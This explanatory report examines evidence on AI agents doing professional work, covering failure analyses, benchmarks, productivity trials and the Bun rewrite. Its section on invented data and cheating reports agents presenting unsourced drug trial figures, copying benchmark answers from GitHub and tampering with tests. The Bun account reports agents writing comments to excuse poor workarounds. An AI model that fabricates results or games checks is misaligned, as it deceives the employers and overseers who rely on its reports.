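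A rough calculation supports Douglas on cost. *Agent Lightning* used about 6,000 examples to improve a small model at software repair. If credit memos need the same number, and an expert paid $200 an hour takes five hours to prepare each task, preparation would take 30,000 hours and cost $6 million. If the model attempts each task eight times and an expert spends an hour grading each memo, grading would add 48,000 hours and $9.6 million. The total of $15.6 million is a lot for one bank but not for a company that sells to every bank. Doing the same for 50 kinds of task in each of 100 professions would cost $78 billion. That is less than half a percent of what US workers earn in a year, which the training company Mechanize puts at about $18 trillion.

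Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where agents can practise. *You Better Mechanize*, by thezvi, quotes the company's launch announcement, which lists Douglas and Patel among its investors, so both had a stake in the question they were debating. The businesses of Mercor, Handshake AI and GDPx's 14 partners show that developers will pay for professional tasks, but not that enough of these tasks would together cover a profession.

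Grading looks like a bigger obstacle than money. Credit memos have no equivalent of a software test suite, and 48,000 hours of expert grading would take 24 people a full year. Developers therefore have a strong reason to use AI judges, but training then rewards whatever the judge scores highly, even when the score is wrong. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did.

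Feng and colleagues also had three frontier models judge the medical answers. The models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but not about the rest of the ranking. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 0.27 and GPT-5.5 −0.20, partly because GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. These figures are rough because there were only four systems to rank, and the judges had little time to reason. Even so, a developer who trained a medical model on GPT-5.5's raw preferences could easily teach it the wrong things.

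### Does training in one profession help in another?

Developers would need far fewer training tasks if practice on credit memos also improved work on insurance claims. Thomson offers some evidence of such transfer. Its average on general tests rose by 3.2 points, and Chen and colleagues report that skills they had not targeted improved too. But most of the average gain came from one test on long documents, where the score rose from 53.0 to 75.3. The average gain on the other eight tests was only 0.9 points. Scores rose by 5.8 points on following instructions and 3.6 on general agent tasks, but fell by 4.0 on coding.

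Working habits seem to transfer here more than expertise does. An agent that learns to read a long contract and follow a brief can use those skills in a bank, but it would still have to learn which definition of EBITDA a lender uses.

Composer's result supports the same conclusion. Although Composer specialises in coding, it performed about as well as GPT-5.5 on tasks from many professions. On the tier that covers every field, Composer passed 18.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 20.0%, a difference of one task. The comparison leaves out the model Composer was built from, so it can't show whether specialising in coding helped with the other professions or just did no harm.

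Frontier models still perform better in some fields than in others. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 averaged about 50% to 55% in business and law, but less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suspect that this is partly because developers train models much more on work close to coding than on other professional work. That difference in training can't fully explain the scores, because agriculture and environmental work was among the highest-scoring fields, alongside computational mathematics. The education tasks may also be harder.

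A good scaffold for one profession may be a poor choice for another. Li and colleagues tested Kimi K3 on the command-line tasks from Agents' Last Exam in two general scaffolds, openJiuwen and PI. It scored 24.8 points higher in openJiuwen than in PI on life-science tasks and 12.0 points higher on business and finance tasks, but 2.3 points lower on computing and mathematics tasks. Each group had only 12 to 19 tasks, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, a bank that chose its scaffold from coding results alone could get much worse results on its own work.

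### Does the gain outlast the next general model?

The lead a model gains from further training usually seems to be temporary. Chen and colleagues estimate that their training was equivalent to up to seven months of general progress. After it, a model that had been roughly level with the November 2025 frontier outperformed several models released in the first half of 2026 on a wide range of tasks. That is impressive for a run that cost less than half a million dollars, but companies have since released stronger general models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

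The owner of a specialised model can renew its lead over general models by repeating the training on a newer model. Chen and colleagues intend their method to be used this way, and they finished Thomson three months after their first experiments with the Qwen model. But the gain may shrink each time if general models have already learned more of the profession. It would shrink faster if skills transfer strongly between professions, because general models would then improve at law while being trained on other work.

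Documents and tools can keep their value for longer, because a firm can connect them to the next model. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT had caught up with the legal products on accuracy but not on sources. A bank's past loan reviews, lending rules and record of which borrowers defaulted are even harder for a general model to replace, because the model's developer has never seen them.

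## Why do the best agents still fail?

Researchers who examine failed runs mostly find poor choices by the model, such as picking the wrong plan, settling on an early guess or overlooking a requirement. Better scaffolds can catch many broken and unfinished files, and written guidance from professionals helps when an agent doesn't know a field's conventions. There is much less evidence that either fixes bad judgement.

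### Missing knowledge or a poor plan?

Sun and colleagues analysed the public tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 failed in Claude Code on Agents' Last Exam, their test of long professional projects. One AI model read the logs of each run and reported what had gone wrong. Another, GPT-4o, sorted the reports into three groups:

- Approach (47%): the agent chose the wrong strategy (30%) or stopped before finishing (17%).
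- Understanding (31%): it lacked professional knowledge (25%) or made something up (6%).
- Execution (22%): the plan was sound, but the output had the wrong format (10%), the code had bugs (8%) or the agent failed to operate a graphical program (4%).

Sun and colleagues' categories don't support their conclusion that domain knowledge is the main bottleneck. The first two groups make up about three quarters of the failures, but approach failures are by definition cases where the agent understood the field and chose the wrong plan. Only 25% of the failures came from missing knowledge, and even that may be too high, because GPT-4o was told to use this category whenever an expert would have avoided the mistake, and an expert would avoid most mistakes.

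A better scaffold would have prevented some of these failures. Opus 4.7 passed 11 more tasks in Cursor than in Claude Code, so switching to Cursor would have reduced failures by about 8%, though chance may explain part of the difference.

The APEX-Agents paper, which tests agents in simulated banks, consultancies and law firms, mentions orchestration only as one of three possible reasons why some runs hit the limit of 250 steps. It doesn't conclude that agents know enough but fail at execution and orchestration, though people sometimes cite it for that view. Gemini 3 Flash hit the limit in 3.2% of its runs and the other closed models did so less often, although Kimi K2 Thinking hit it in 29.8%. Nearly all the closed models' failed runs ended with an answer that met only some of the criteria or none, which doesn't show why the answer was wrong. When the same agent both passed and failed a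 task, its successful runs were about six steps shorter, so a higher limit would probably help little.

Lau and colleagues took a third approach with GPT-5.4's failures on their investment banking tasks. An AI model picked out the earliest clear mistake in each failed run, and the team grouped the mistakes into four kinds:

- Faulty code or spreadsheet formulas (41%).
- Errors of reasoning (27%), such as adding cost savings to a company's revenue.
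- Giving up on finding data (18%).
- Inventing data (13%).

This is weaker evidence for the execution view than it looks, because the labels obscure some of the similarity to Sun and colleagues' results. One "code" failure came from a task to build a spreadsheet showing how the software company Datadog's earnings would change if it bought PagerDuty. A banker needs to be able to change the price and see the results update. GPT-5.4 wrote a helper function for inserting formulas but never used it. Instead, it did all the calculations in Python and pasted in fixed numbers. Lau and colleagues count this as a coding mistake, but Sun and colleagues might well have called it a wrong strategy. The two sets of percentages therefore don't show which kind of failure is more common.

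### When professional guidance helps

To test whether missing knowledge holds agents back, Lau and colleagues asked bankers to add two kinds of help to the prompts: the definitions, conventions and ways of reasoning that an experienced banker would know, and guidance on layout and labelling. Both raised the scores significantly, so specialised instructions can reduce this kind of failure without any change to the model. But a banker has to anticipate the agent's mistakes and write the instructions, which is part of the work the agent was meant to save.

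Further training might give a model the same knowledge once, for all its users. Lau and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 80 of the banking tasks and tested them on the other 20. The smaller model's average score rose from 1% to 13%, and the larger one's from 3% to 14% with the better of two methods. Both models started near zero and may have learned mainly to use their tools more, so a frontier model might gain much less.

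A newer general model doesn't always learn the convention either. Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6 both filled their financial models with fixed numbers instead of formulas, which bankers consider unacceptable. The flaw is also easy to miss. When bankers compared pairs of outputs without a rubric, many later admitted they hadn't checked for formulas.

### Settling too early on an answer

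Strong models often fail by forming a wrong idea at the start and sticking to it. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a test in which agents answer 80 questions from real spreadsheets and documents. The company classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models, and in 57% of them the agent had committed early to a wrong source or interpretation and defended it until the end. An attempt could show several faults. The median model overrode the evidence with a general assumption in 43% of its failures and misread a specialist term in 38%.

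In the bakery review, the agent might mistake a column of forecast cash flows for actual ones in its second step. The memo would then be wrong even if the agent did every later step correctly.

Running an agent several times and choosing the best answer could reduce failures without a new model. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64% of the questions correctly on an average attempt, and 81% at least once in five attempts. Perfect selection would therefore add 17 percentage points, but the agent would still miss 19% of the questions, and a real selection method would sometimes choose a wrong answer. The models also failed in different ways in the same scaffold. Misread terms appeared in 23% of Grok 4.5's failures and 48% of Kimi K3's, which suggests the difference comes from the models.

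The same haste affects agents that act as well as answer questions. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built 656 cases where the agent should act only after establishing certain facts. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, it must confirm that this charge is a duplicate, is eligible for a refund and has the right amount. Reading the amount of a different charge doesn't count, even if the two amounts match.

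When given the facts and asked whether a proposed action was right, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code judged correctly 97.7% of the time. When it had to find the facts itself and then take one action, it succeeded in 60.3% of cases. In 38.8% of the runs where it acted, it acted before it had all the required evidence. Whenever it acted after getting the evidence, it did the right thing. The two success rates come from different sets of cases, but three other pairings of model and scaffold showed a similar drop on identical cases, from at least 95% to at most 52%. These agents could recognise the right action, so missing knowledge explains little of the failure.

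Changing the scaffold had mixed effects. Lin and colleagues compared each model's own scaffold with a simple shared one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 4.4 points higher in its own scaffold than in the shared one, while GLM-5.2 scored 6.8 points lower. For Opus 5 and the other two models, the differences could have been due to chance.

In 43 cases, the researchers made a decisive record unavailable, and three cheaper models still acted about half the time. Warning them that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect, though 43 cases may be too few to detect a modest one. A bank could instead write software that blocks a payment until the agent has opened certain records. This should work for checks the bank can list in advance, but not for those it can't, where judgement is most useful.

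### Overlooked requirements

Stronger models also fail in ways that are harder to see. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) compares failures across models on projects with thousands of files. Weaker models most often missed relevant files or submitted nothing usable. Stronger ones more often produced a usable document that left out some requirements, including requirements hidden across several sources. The Decoder describes this as failing "more quietly". A client can spot a missing document immediately, but can only tell that a budget exceeds a limit agreed in an email if they know about the email.

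Scattered information explains only some of the failures. The strongest group of models failed about 45% of the checks that needed nothing beyond the prompt, and about 60% of those that needed five or more files. The two kinds of check may differ in other ways too, but a better search tool alone would probably raise the pass rate on the many-file checks by no more than about 15 points.

Better models seem to help here, since pass rates fell less for the strongest models than for weaker ones as the number of files rose. A scaffold can keep showing the agent a list of requirements, but such lists helped little in the NanoHarness experiments on rebuilding programs. The agent also has to find a requirement before it can list it.

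### Broken and unfinished files

A scaffold is best placed to catch the simplest failures. Scale AI reviewed hundreds of rejected submissions from the launch of the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. The categories overlap, but 45.6% of these submissions were below professional quality, 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, 17.6% had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 14.8% had files that didn't match each other. One agent was asked to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a ring, but it ignored the picture and submitted two amateurish new images showing two different rings.

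These categories describe what was wrong with the work, but not why. Still, an ordinary program can detect an empty folder or a truncated video, and prompting GPT-5 to inspect its finished pages eliminated the black squares in its PDFs on GDPval. Some newer models inspect their work without special prompting. In AA-Briefcase, where all models use the same scaffold, Claude Fable 5 looked at images of its work about 21 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about once every ten tasks.

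Poor quality is harder to fix with scaffolding. On the Remote Labor Index, more time and better software barely helped the models of late 2025, and most later gains came with new models.

Scaffolds also can't make a model use the feedback they provide. In one of the banking tasks, an agent needed several company filings to compare bonds. When it requested a file that was unavailable, it got a clear error message naming another tool that would list the available ones. The agent had already used that tool successfully, but it repeated the failed request several times and then declared the work complete with one of the five documents. When making a slide about the company Zoom, the same agent wrote a script that crashed with a clear error message because it called a function that doesn't exist. The agent deleted the line without replacing it and submitted a slide that scored 11 out of 100.

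Better models make fewer such errors. On these tasks, 12.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's tool calls failed, compared with 5.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.3% for GPT-5.4.

### Learning on the job

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that the main thing models lack is the ability to improve with practice. People are useful largely because they build up context, study their own failures and pick up small improvements as they work. Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. No notes would be good enough for a beginner to play well on the first try.

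Patel accepted that models learn during a session. When a model helped draft an essay, its suggestions could become good after several paragraphs of corrections, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Having the model write itself a summary might work for software, which is mostly text, but Patel expected this to be brittle in other fields.

The most detailed test of learning within a session is ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), published in July. It has 134 tasks, including 19 in professional fields such as finance and law. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours and can submit drafts to a hidden judge, which returns scores or comments. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score an agent had reached by time t closely followed this curve:

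S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the level where the scores flatten out, t_mid is the time to reach half of that level, and β is the steepness of the rise. The proposed explanation is that each solved part of a task makes other parts easier, so progress speeds up at first and then slows as fewer parts remain. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after 12, gaining only 0.4 points in the last two hours.

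A rising best score could come from luck, since more attempts give more chances of a good one. The researchers tested this by giving Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run scored 43.0 points, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1, so the agent was making use of its earlier work. On a larger set of tasks, scores after 12 hours were 4.4 points higher with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, even though the agent could save notes and files in both cases. That supports Patel's suspicion that summaries lose something.

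Newer models also improve their scores faster while working on a task. On 18 tasks where all the models started with similar scores, the gain over two hours grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In the fitted trend, the gain doubles about every three months. This might be partly because newer models are better at the tasks themselves, which a first attempt doesn't always reveal.

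*EdgeBench* shows that agents can learn from feedback. It doesn't test Patel's main point, because each run ends with the task and the agent never has to apply what it learned to the next one. The feedback is also much richer than an office would provide. In one 12-hour run, the agent submitted 224 drafts, about one every three minutes, which is far more often than a manager at the bank would review a loan memo. Only 27 of those drafts noticeably improved its best score.

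The evidence that agents learn from one job to the next is weaker. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, stored lessons raised GPT-5.4's score on command-line tasks, but the lessons came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, and the full improved scaffold brought almost no gain on a different set of tasks. So stored lessons can help with repeated work, but these results give little reason to expect them to build general skill.

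AA-Briefcase could provide a better test because its tasks build on each other over several weeks of a project. Agents currently start each task without their own earlier work. Researchers could let one group of agents keep its drafts and corrections, make another start each task afresh, and see whether the performance gap widens by the final week. If the gap didn't widen, better memory software would have failed on work that should suit it, and Patel's case for changing the models themselves would be much stronger.

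### Invented data and cheating

Agents sometimes fail in ways that the finished work doesn't show. In one banking task, an agent had to compare several drugs on a slide and cite a source for every figure. It noted that it needed a firmer source for one drug, eblasakimab, to avoid relying on memory, but a search returned no filings. It still put precise clinical trial results for the drug on the slide, with no warning that it had found no source for them.

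Agents can also cheat, for example by tampering with a test or copying a published answer, to get a result accepted without doing the work. One frontier model copied solutions from GitHub on SWE-Bench Pro, and it solved about a third fewer of those tasks once Dan and colleagues blocked the site.

Even a low rate of cheating adds up over many jobs. If an agent had an independent 2% chance of cheating on each job, it would have about a 64% chance of cheating at least once in 50 jobs.

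Undetected cheating inflates benchmark scores. An agent that does 50 of 100 tasks properly and convincingly fakes another five scores 55%. Those five faked results may be worse for an employer than no result, because if the agent had admitted failure, the employer would know that someone still needed to do the work.

The setup around an agent can remove some opportunities to cheat. *EdgeBench*, for example, runs its hidden tests on a separate system that the agent can't open, so it can't look up the answers. But that wouldn't stop an agent from inventing a trial result, which someone would have to check against the source.

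## Does benchmark success carry over into deployed work?

Benchmark success carries over only partly into real work. In the closest test so far, people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed a benchmark's tests. In most workplace experiments, people produce more with AI, but nearly all of these experiments tested old models. They also compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they can't show what an agent could do alone.

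### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, grades a patch (a proposed change to the code) by running automated tests. In real projects, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the project) also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the shared code.

METR (2026) paid four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches. They worked on GitHub as they normally would and either accepted each patch or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had instructed the agents to write any. This made the review slightly easier for the agents than a real one.

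The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, scores from maintainers were still 24 percentage points lower on average than scores from the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower without it.

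The comparison with people is unequal because most human developers revise their patches after comments from a maintainer, while the agents had one attempt. METR concludes that the benchmark score overstates how much of the agents' first-draft code a project could use, not that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but many were only verbose or ignored the project's standards. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of these complaints about quality, but didn't test this. If it could, that would support the claim that scaffolding still holds models back. Newer models also improved without better prompting, and most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

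Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is more than a year old. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments seemed to widen with newer models, but this trend was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that led the field at release. The size of the gap for today's models is therefore unknown.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write a test for one particular fix, so the test may reject other valid fixes. This probably matters little here, because METR found such a mistake in only one of the 27 issues it checked.

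### Timing developers with and without AI

A patch can be good enough to merge and still take longer to produce with AI. In a trial in early 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers still believed AI had sped them up, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains.

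A slowdown doesn't prove that the models couldn't do the work. Suppose a developer gives an agent 20 hours' worth of tasks from a 40-hour week, and the agent eventually completes them all. If explaining the tasks and checking and fixing the results takes the developer 12 hours, the week's work takes 32 hours, or 20% less. If it takes 28 hours, the total is 48 hours, or 20% more.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown. Bowley warns against quoting the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

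By then, the developers' enthusiasm for AI had made the experiment hard to run. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put others off. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they didn't submit some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that might take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

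Holding back a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial will show no saving.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes holding back important or daunting tasks and large, open-ended ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the second trial with assumptions that deliberately favoured AI. This raised the estimated speedup from 6% overall to 20%, but no reanalysis can measure the speedup on tasks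 that developers never submitted.

Developers who run several agents at once also can't easily say how long each task took, because they do other things while they wait. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, and trials in which each person uses AI for all tasks or none.

### Experiments in other jobs

Much of the early evidence that AI helps people at work came from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support staff as their employer introduced an assistant built on a GPT model. Productivity rose by about 15% on average, and by 34% for novices according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). The assistant seems to have passed on the habits of the best staff. Some of the gain came from what people learned, since *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that when the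 assistant was offline, staff who had used it still handled chats faster than they did before they had it.

That assistant is several generations old, but a more recent study also found the largest gains among weaker staff. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of Alibaba's customer service staff an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Staff with the assistant finished chats sooner and got better ratings, but it did not significantly change how often customers returned with the same problem within three days. Ratings can apparently improve without problems being solved more reliably, and GDPval's preference scores may have the same weakness.

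The top fifth of Alibaba's staff did worse with the assistant, with lower ratings and more customers coming back. They used it less than their colleagues did, so too much trust in its advice is an unlikely cause. Ni and colleagues think it disrupted the way these staff moved between several chats at once. The paper's company data suggest the experiment took place around the start of 2024, so a current model might give better advice, but it wouldn't necessarily disrupt them less.

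Marketing shows a similar mix of gains and limits. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or an AI agent on advertisements. The pairs with an AI made 50% more ads per worker and wrote better text, but their images were no better and their ads were more alike. The study first appeared in March 2025, before the large improvement in visual work on the Remote Labor Index, so the result for images may be out of date.

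AI can also make people's work worse when the task is beyond the model. In an experiment summarised in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, consultants who used GPT-4 on such a task were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. If consultants can't tell which tasks are beyond the model, the harm on those tasks may offset the gains from using AI on others.

Few experiments of this kind have tested agents. *Agentic Delegation* reviews several of the best-known ones, including two that found gains of 26% and 56% for programmers, and reports that all of them tested assistants that complete a line of code or answer questions. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compares open-source projects that adopted coding agents with similar projects. Work sped up a lot at first, but only in projects with no sign of earlier AI use. Projects that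 already had AI in their code editors gained little or only briefly. Projects choose when to adopt agents, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The agents also date from 2025 or earlier.

### How much work people hand over

The Anthropic Economic Index classifies a conversation with Claude as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that 52% of conversations were augmentation in November 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that the share had risen slightly by February 2026, although more capable models had come out in between.

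The latest edition, from June 2026, instead compares how much users leave to the model in different products. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude's autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. To produce a blog post, the median chat or Cowork user went through 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

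More capable models explain only part of this. Among sessions that used a Sonnet model, Claude Code still led by 0.26 points. The scaffold may affect how much people hand over, as supporters of the claim would expect. But people may also open Claude Code because they have already decided to delegate. And a user may send only one prompt because the first result was good, because they gave up, or because they didn't read the result carefully.

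Anthropic also asked about 9,700 users what share of their work tasks AI could already do on its own. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that 33% chose 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% chose 60% to 90%, and about 4% chose nearly everything. These figures are weaker than the headline, since about half of the users put the share at 30% or more, but only 18% at 60% or more. Most of these users, then, don't report that AI can do most of their work alone.

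The sample probably makes AI look more useful than it is in the average office. About 30% of respondents work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and the survey left out infrequent users. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share about 10 points lower than people in their first year. Many users said AI lacks the judgement and awareness of context that their work requires.

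Usage records can also give a rough idea of how often the model succeeds. In data from November 2025, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer, as it does in time-horizon tests. Accounting for failures cut the company's estimate of AI's effect on productivity roughly in half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. The data come from just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and a transcript can't show whether a client later rejected the work.

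Anthropic's own staff hand over more work than most users do. In August 2025, they used Claude in about 60% of their work but said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of it, according to a survey described in Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that a year later, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Led" means that Claude carried a task from start to finish under human supervision. Both the models and the tools around them changed during those six months, so we can't tell which caused the rise.

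### Output inside firms

The most recent detailed figures on output also come from Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that output per person rose in many jobs as agents spread through the company. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives the changes between December 2025 and May 2026.

| Output per person | May 2026 as a multiple of December 2025 |
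|---|---|
| Code commits (saved changes) per engineer | 5.1 |
| Data queries per scientist | 3.1 |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1 |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7 |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 |
| Invoices processed per accounts payable employee | 1.4 |

Gains on this scale would be remarkable, but the counts are weak evidence of value. A commit can be any size, so agents may make more of them without doing more work. Anthropic was also growing fast, so its salespeople might have closed more deals even without AI.

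Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't yet done so. The adopters' code output rose sharply after they started. AI-written code was no more likely than human code to need deleting or reverting later, which partly eases the concern raised by the merge study. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the adopters may already have been more productive or have had larger projects. The adopters also work for the company that makes the agents, have early access to new models, and probably know better than most people how to use them.

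Even there, people limit how much the agents can do. By August 2026, agents directed by staff worked about six hours for every hour an employee worked, but about 80% of the time in these sessions was spent waiting for a person. If people took just as long to reply, a model that worked instantly would shorten the sessions by at most 20%. But a more capable model might need fewer replies, so the waiting could reflect the model's limits as well as a shortage of human attention.

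Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 of the company's business customers, including law practices, dental groups and a trucking firm. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that most of the benefits they described were extra output rather than lower costs. About half of these gains came from doing existing work faster, and the rest came from better or new services, such as an AI agent that answers a dental office's calls at night. But the study left out firms that had tried Claude and dropped it, according to TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, so it can show how AI helps the businesses where it works but not how common they are.

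Employment is a weak test of what the models can do. If programmers can do their work in half the time, their employer could dismiss half of them or keep them all and build twice as much software. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) separates AI's effect on the speed of existing tasks from its effects on how much software a firm produces and who does which work, and these effects can work in opposite directions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory had found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of executives and also found little sign of a near-term fall in total employment. Both results are consistent with weak models, but also with strong models that employers are slow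 to use or that help employers sell more.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026, one engineer used agents to finish a project that would normally take a team a year or more. Bun is a widely used program for running, testing and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days.

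Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That seems plausible, since The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says that such rewrites take around 18 months with luck. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Three engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost $600,000, but Sumner says the team would never have spent a year on this. Without AI, they would have kept the old version and continued fixing its bugs.

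Sumner didn't simply ask for a translation. The work went through several stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. Agents tried the guide on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. One agent translated each file. Two others, which had not seen the first agent's reasoning, looked for errors, and a fourth made the corrections.
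4. Agents fixed the compiler's error messages, then worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude were running. Early on, some of them ran commands that interfered with the others' unsaved work, so Sumner banned those commands. When agents began to write long comments to excuse poor workarounds, Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject them. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions whenever a mistake kept recurring.

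This kind of work suits agents unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, so the agents didn't have to work out what a client wanted. Bun's tests make more than a million checks and are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both versions. An agent could quickly find out whether a change had worked without asking anyone. The project was also easy to divide into files, and mistakes didn't harm users while the new version was unfinished.

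The agents still made mistakes that the tests missed. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, an agent left in a placeholder that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since June.

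Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product. But the result is in public use, which makes it much easier to check than a claim about productivity. It shows agents can complete a very large project to a standard that users accept, but a single success that its author chose to report can't show how often such projects fail.

Both the model and the scaffold seem to have mattered. Sumner began the project to test a new model and at first didn't expect it to work. Willison (2026) calls the process "extremely sophisticated" engineering, and few employers have someone who could design it. Even a bank with such a person would have no old version of the bakery memo for its agents to translate.

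## What must an employer add before an agent's work can be used?

Before a bank can use an agent's credit memo, people have to give the agent access to the bank's systems, tell it things nobody has written down, say clearly what they want, check the result and answer for any mistakes. Checking is the easiest of these to measure, and with the models of 2025 it took most of the time the agent saved.

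### Access and permissions

An agent needs the loan file, the chain's accounts and the owner's emails to write the bakery memo, and these are all confidential. Bain's *The future of opex in the agent economy* describes companies where each extra source of data needs its own approval and staff don't know who can grant it.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of what employers add before they use an agent's work. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed the developers of 86 agents that were in use or on trial. About 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

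Employers mostly reduced the risk by restricting the agent. One agent that investigates software failures can write reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Another has only the permissions of the employee using it. In five of the 20 cases, old computer systems and their security rules limited what the agent could do or where the company could use it. A better model wouldn't remove these limits, although a company might relax them for an agent it trusted more.

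### Unwritten knowledge and unclear requests

The essay *Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation* uses the term "specification gap" for whatever a request leaves open. The model has to fill this gap from general knowledge or local information. The question "Should we renew the bakery loan?" leaves out whether the bank would accept a smaller loan and how much it wants to keep this customer. An experienced analyst might remember that the committee rejected a similar chain in the spring because all its shops had the same landlord. A search tool can't find that reason if nobody recorded it.

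People can write such things down, but a company with thousands of connected workflows would have to keep the instructions for all of them up to date. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the work comes up. Suppose an expert spends 40 hours writing the bank's lending habits into a skill, and each memo then takes staff 2.5 hours less. Staff will have saved those 40 hours after 16 memos. If the bank writes only five such memos a year, that takes more than three years, and its habits may have changed by then.

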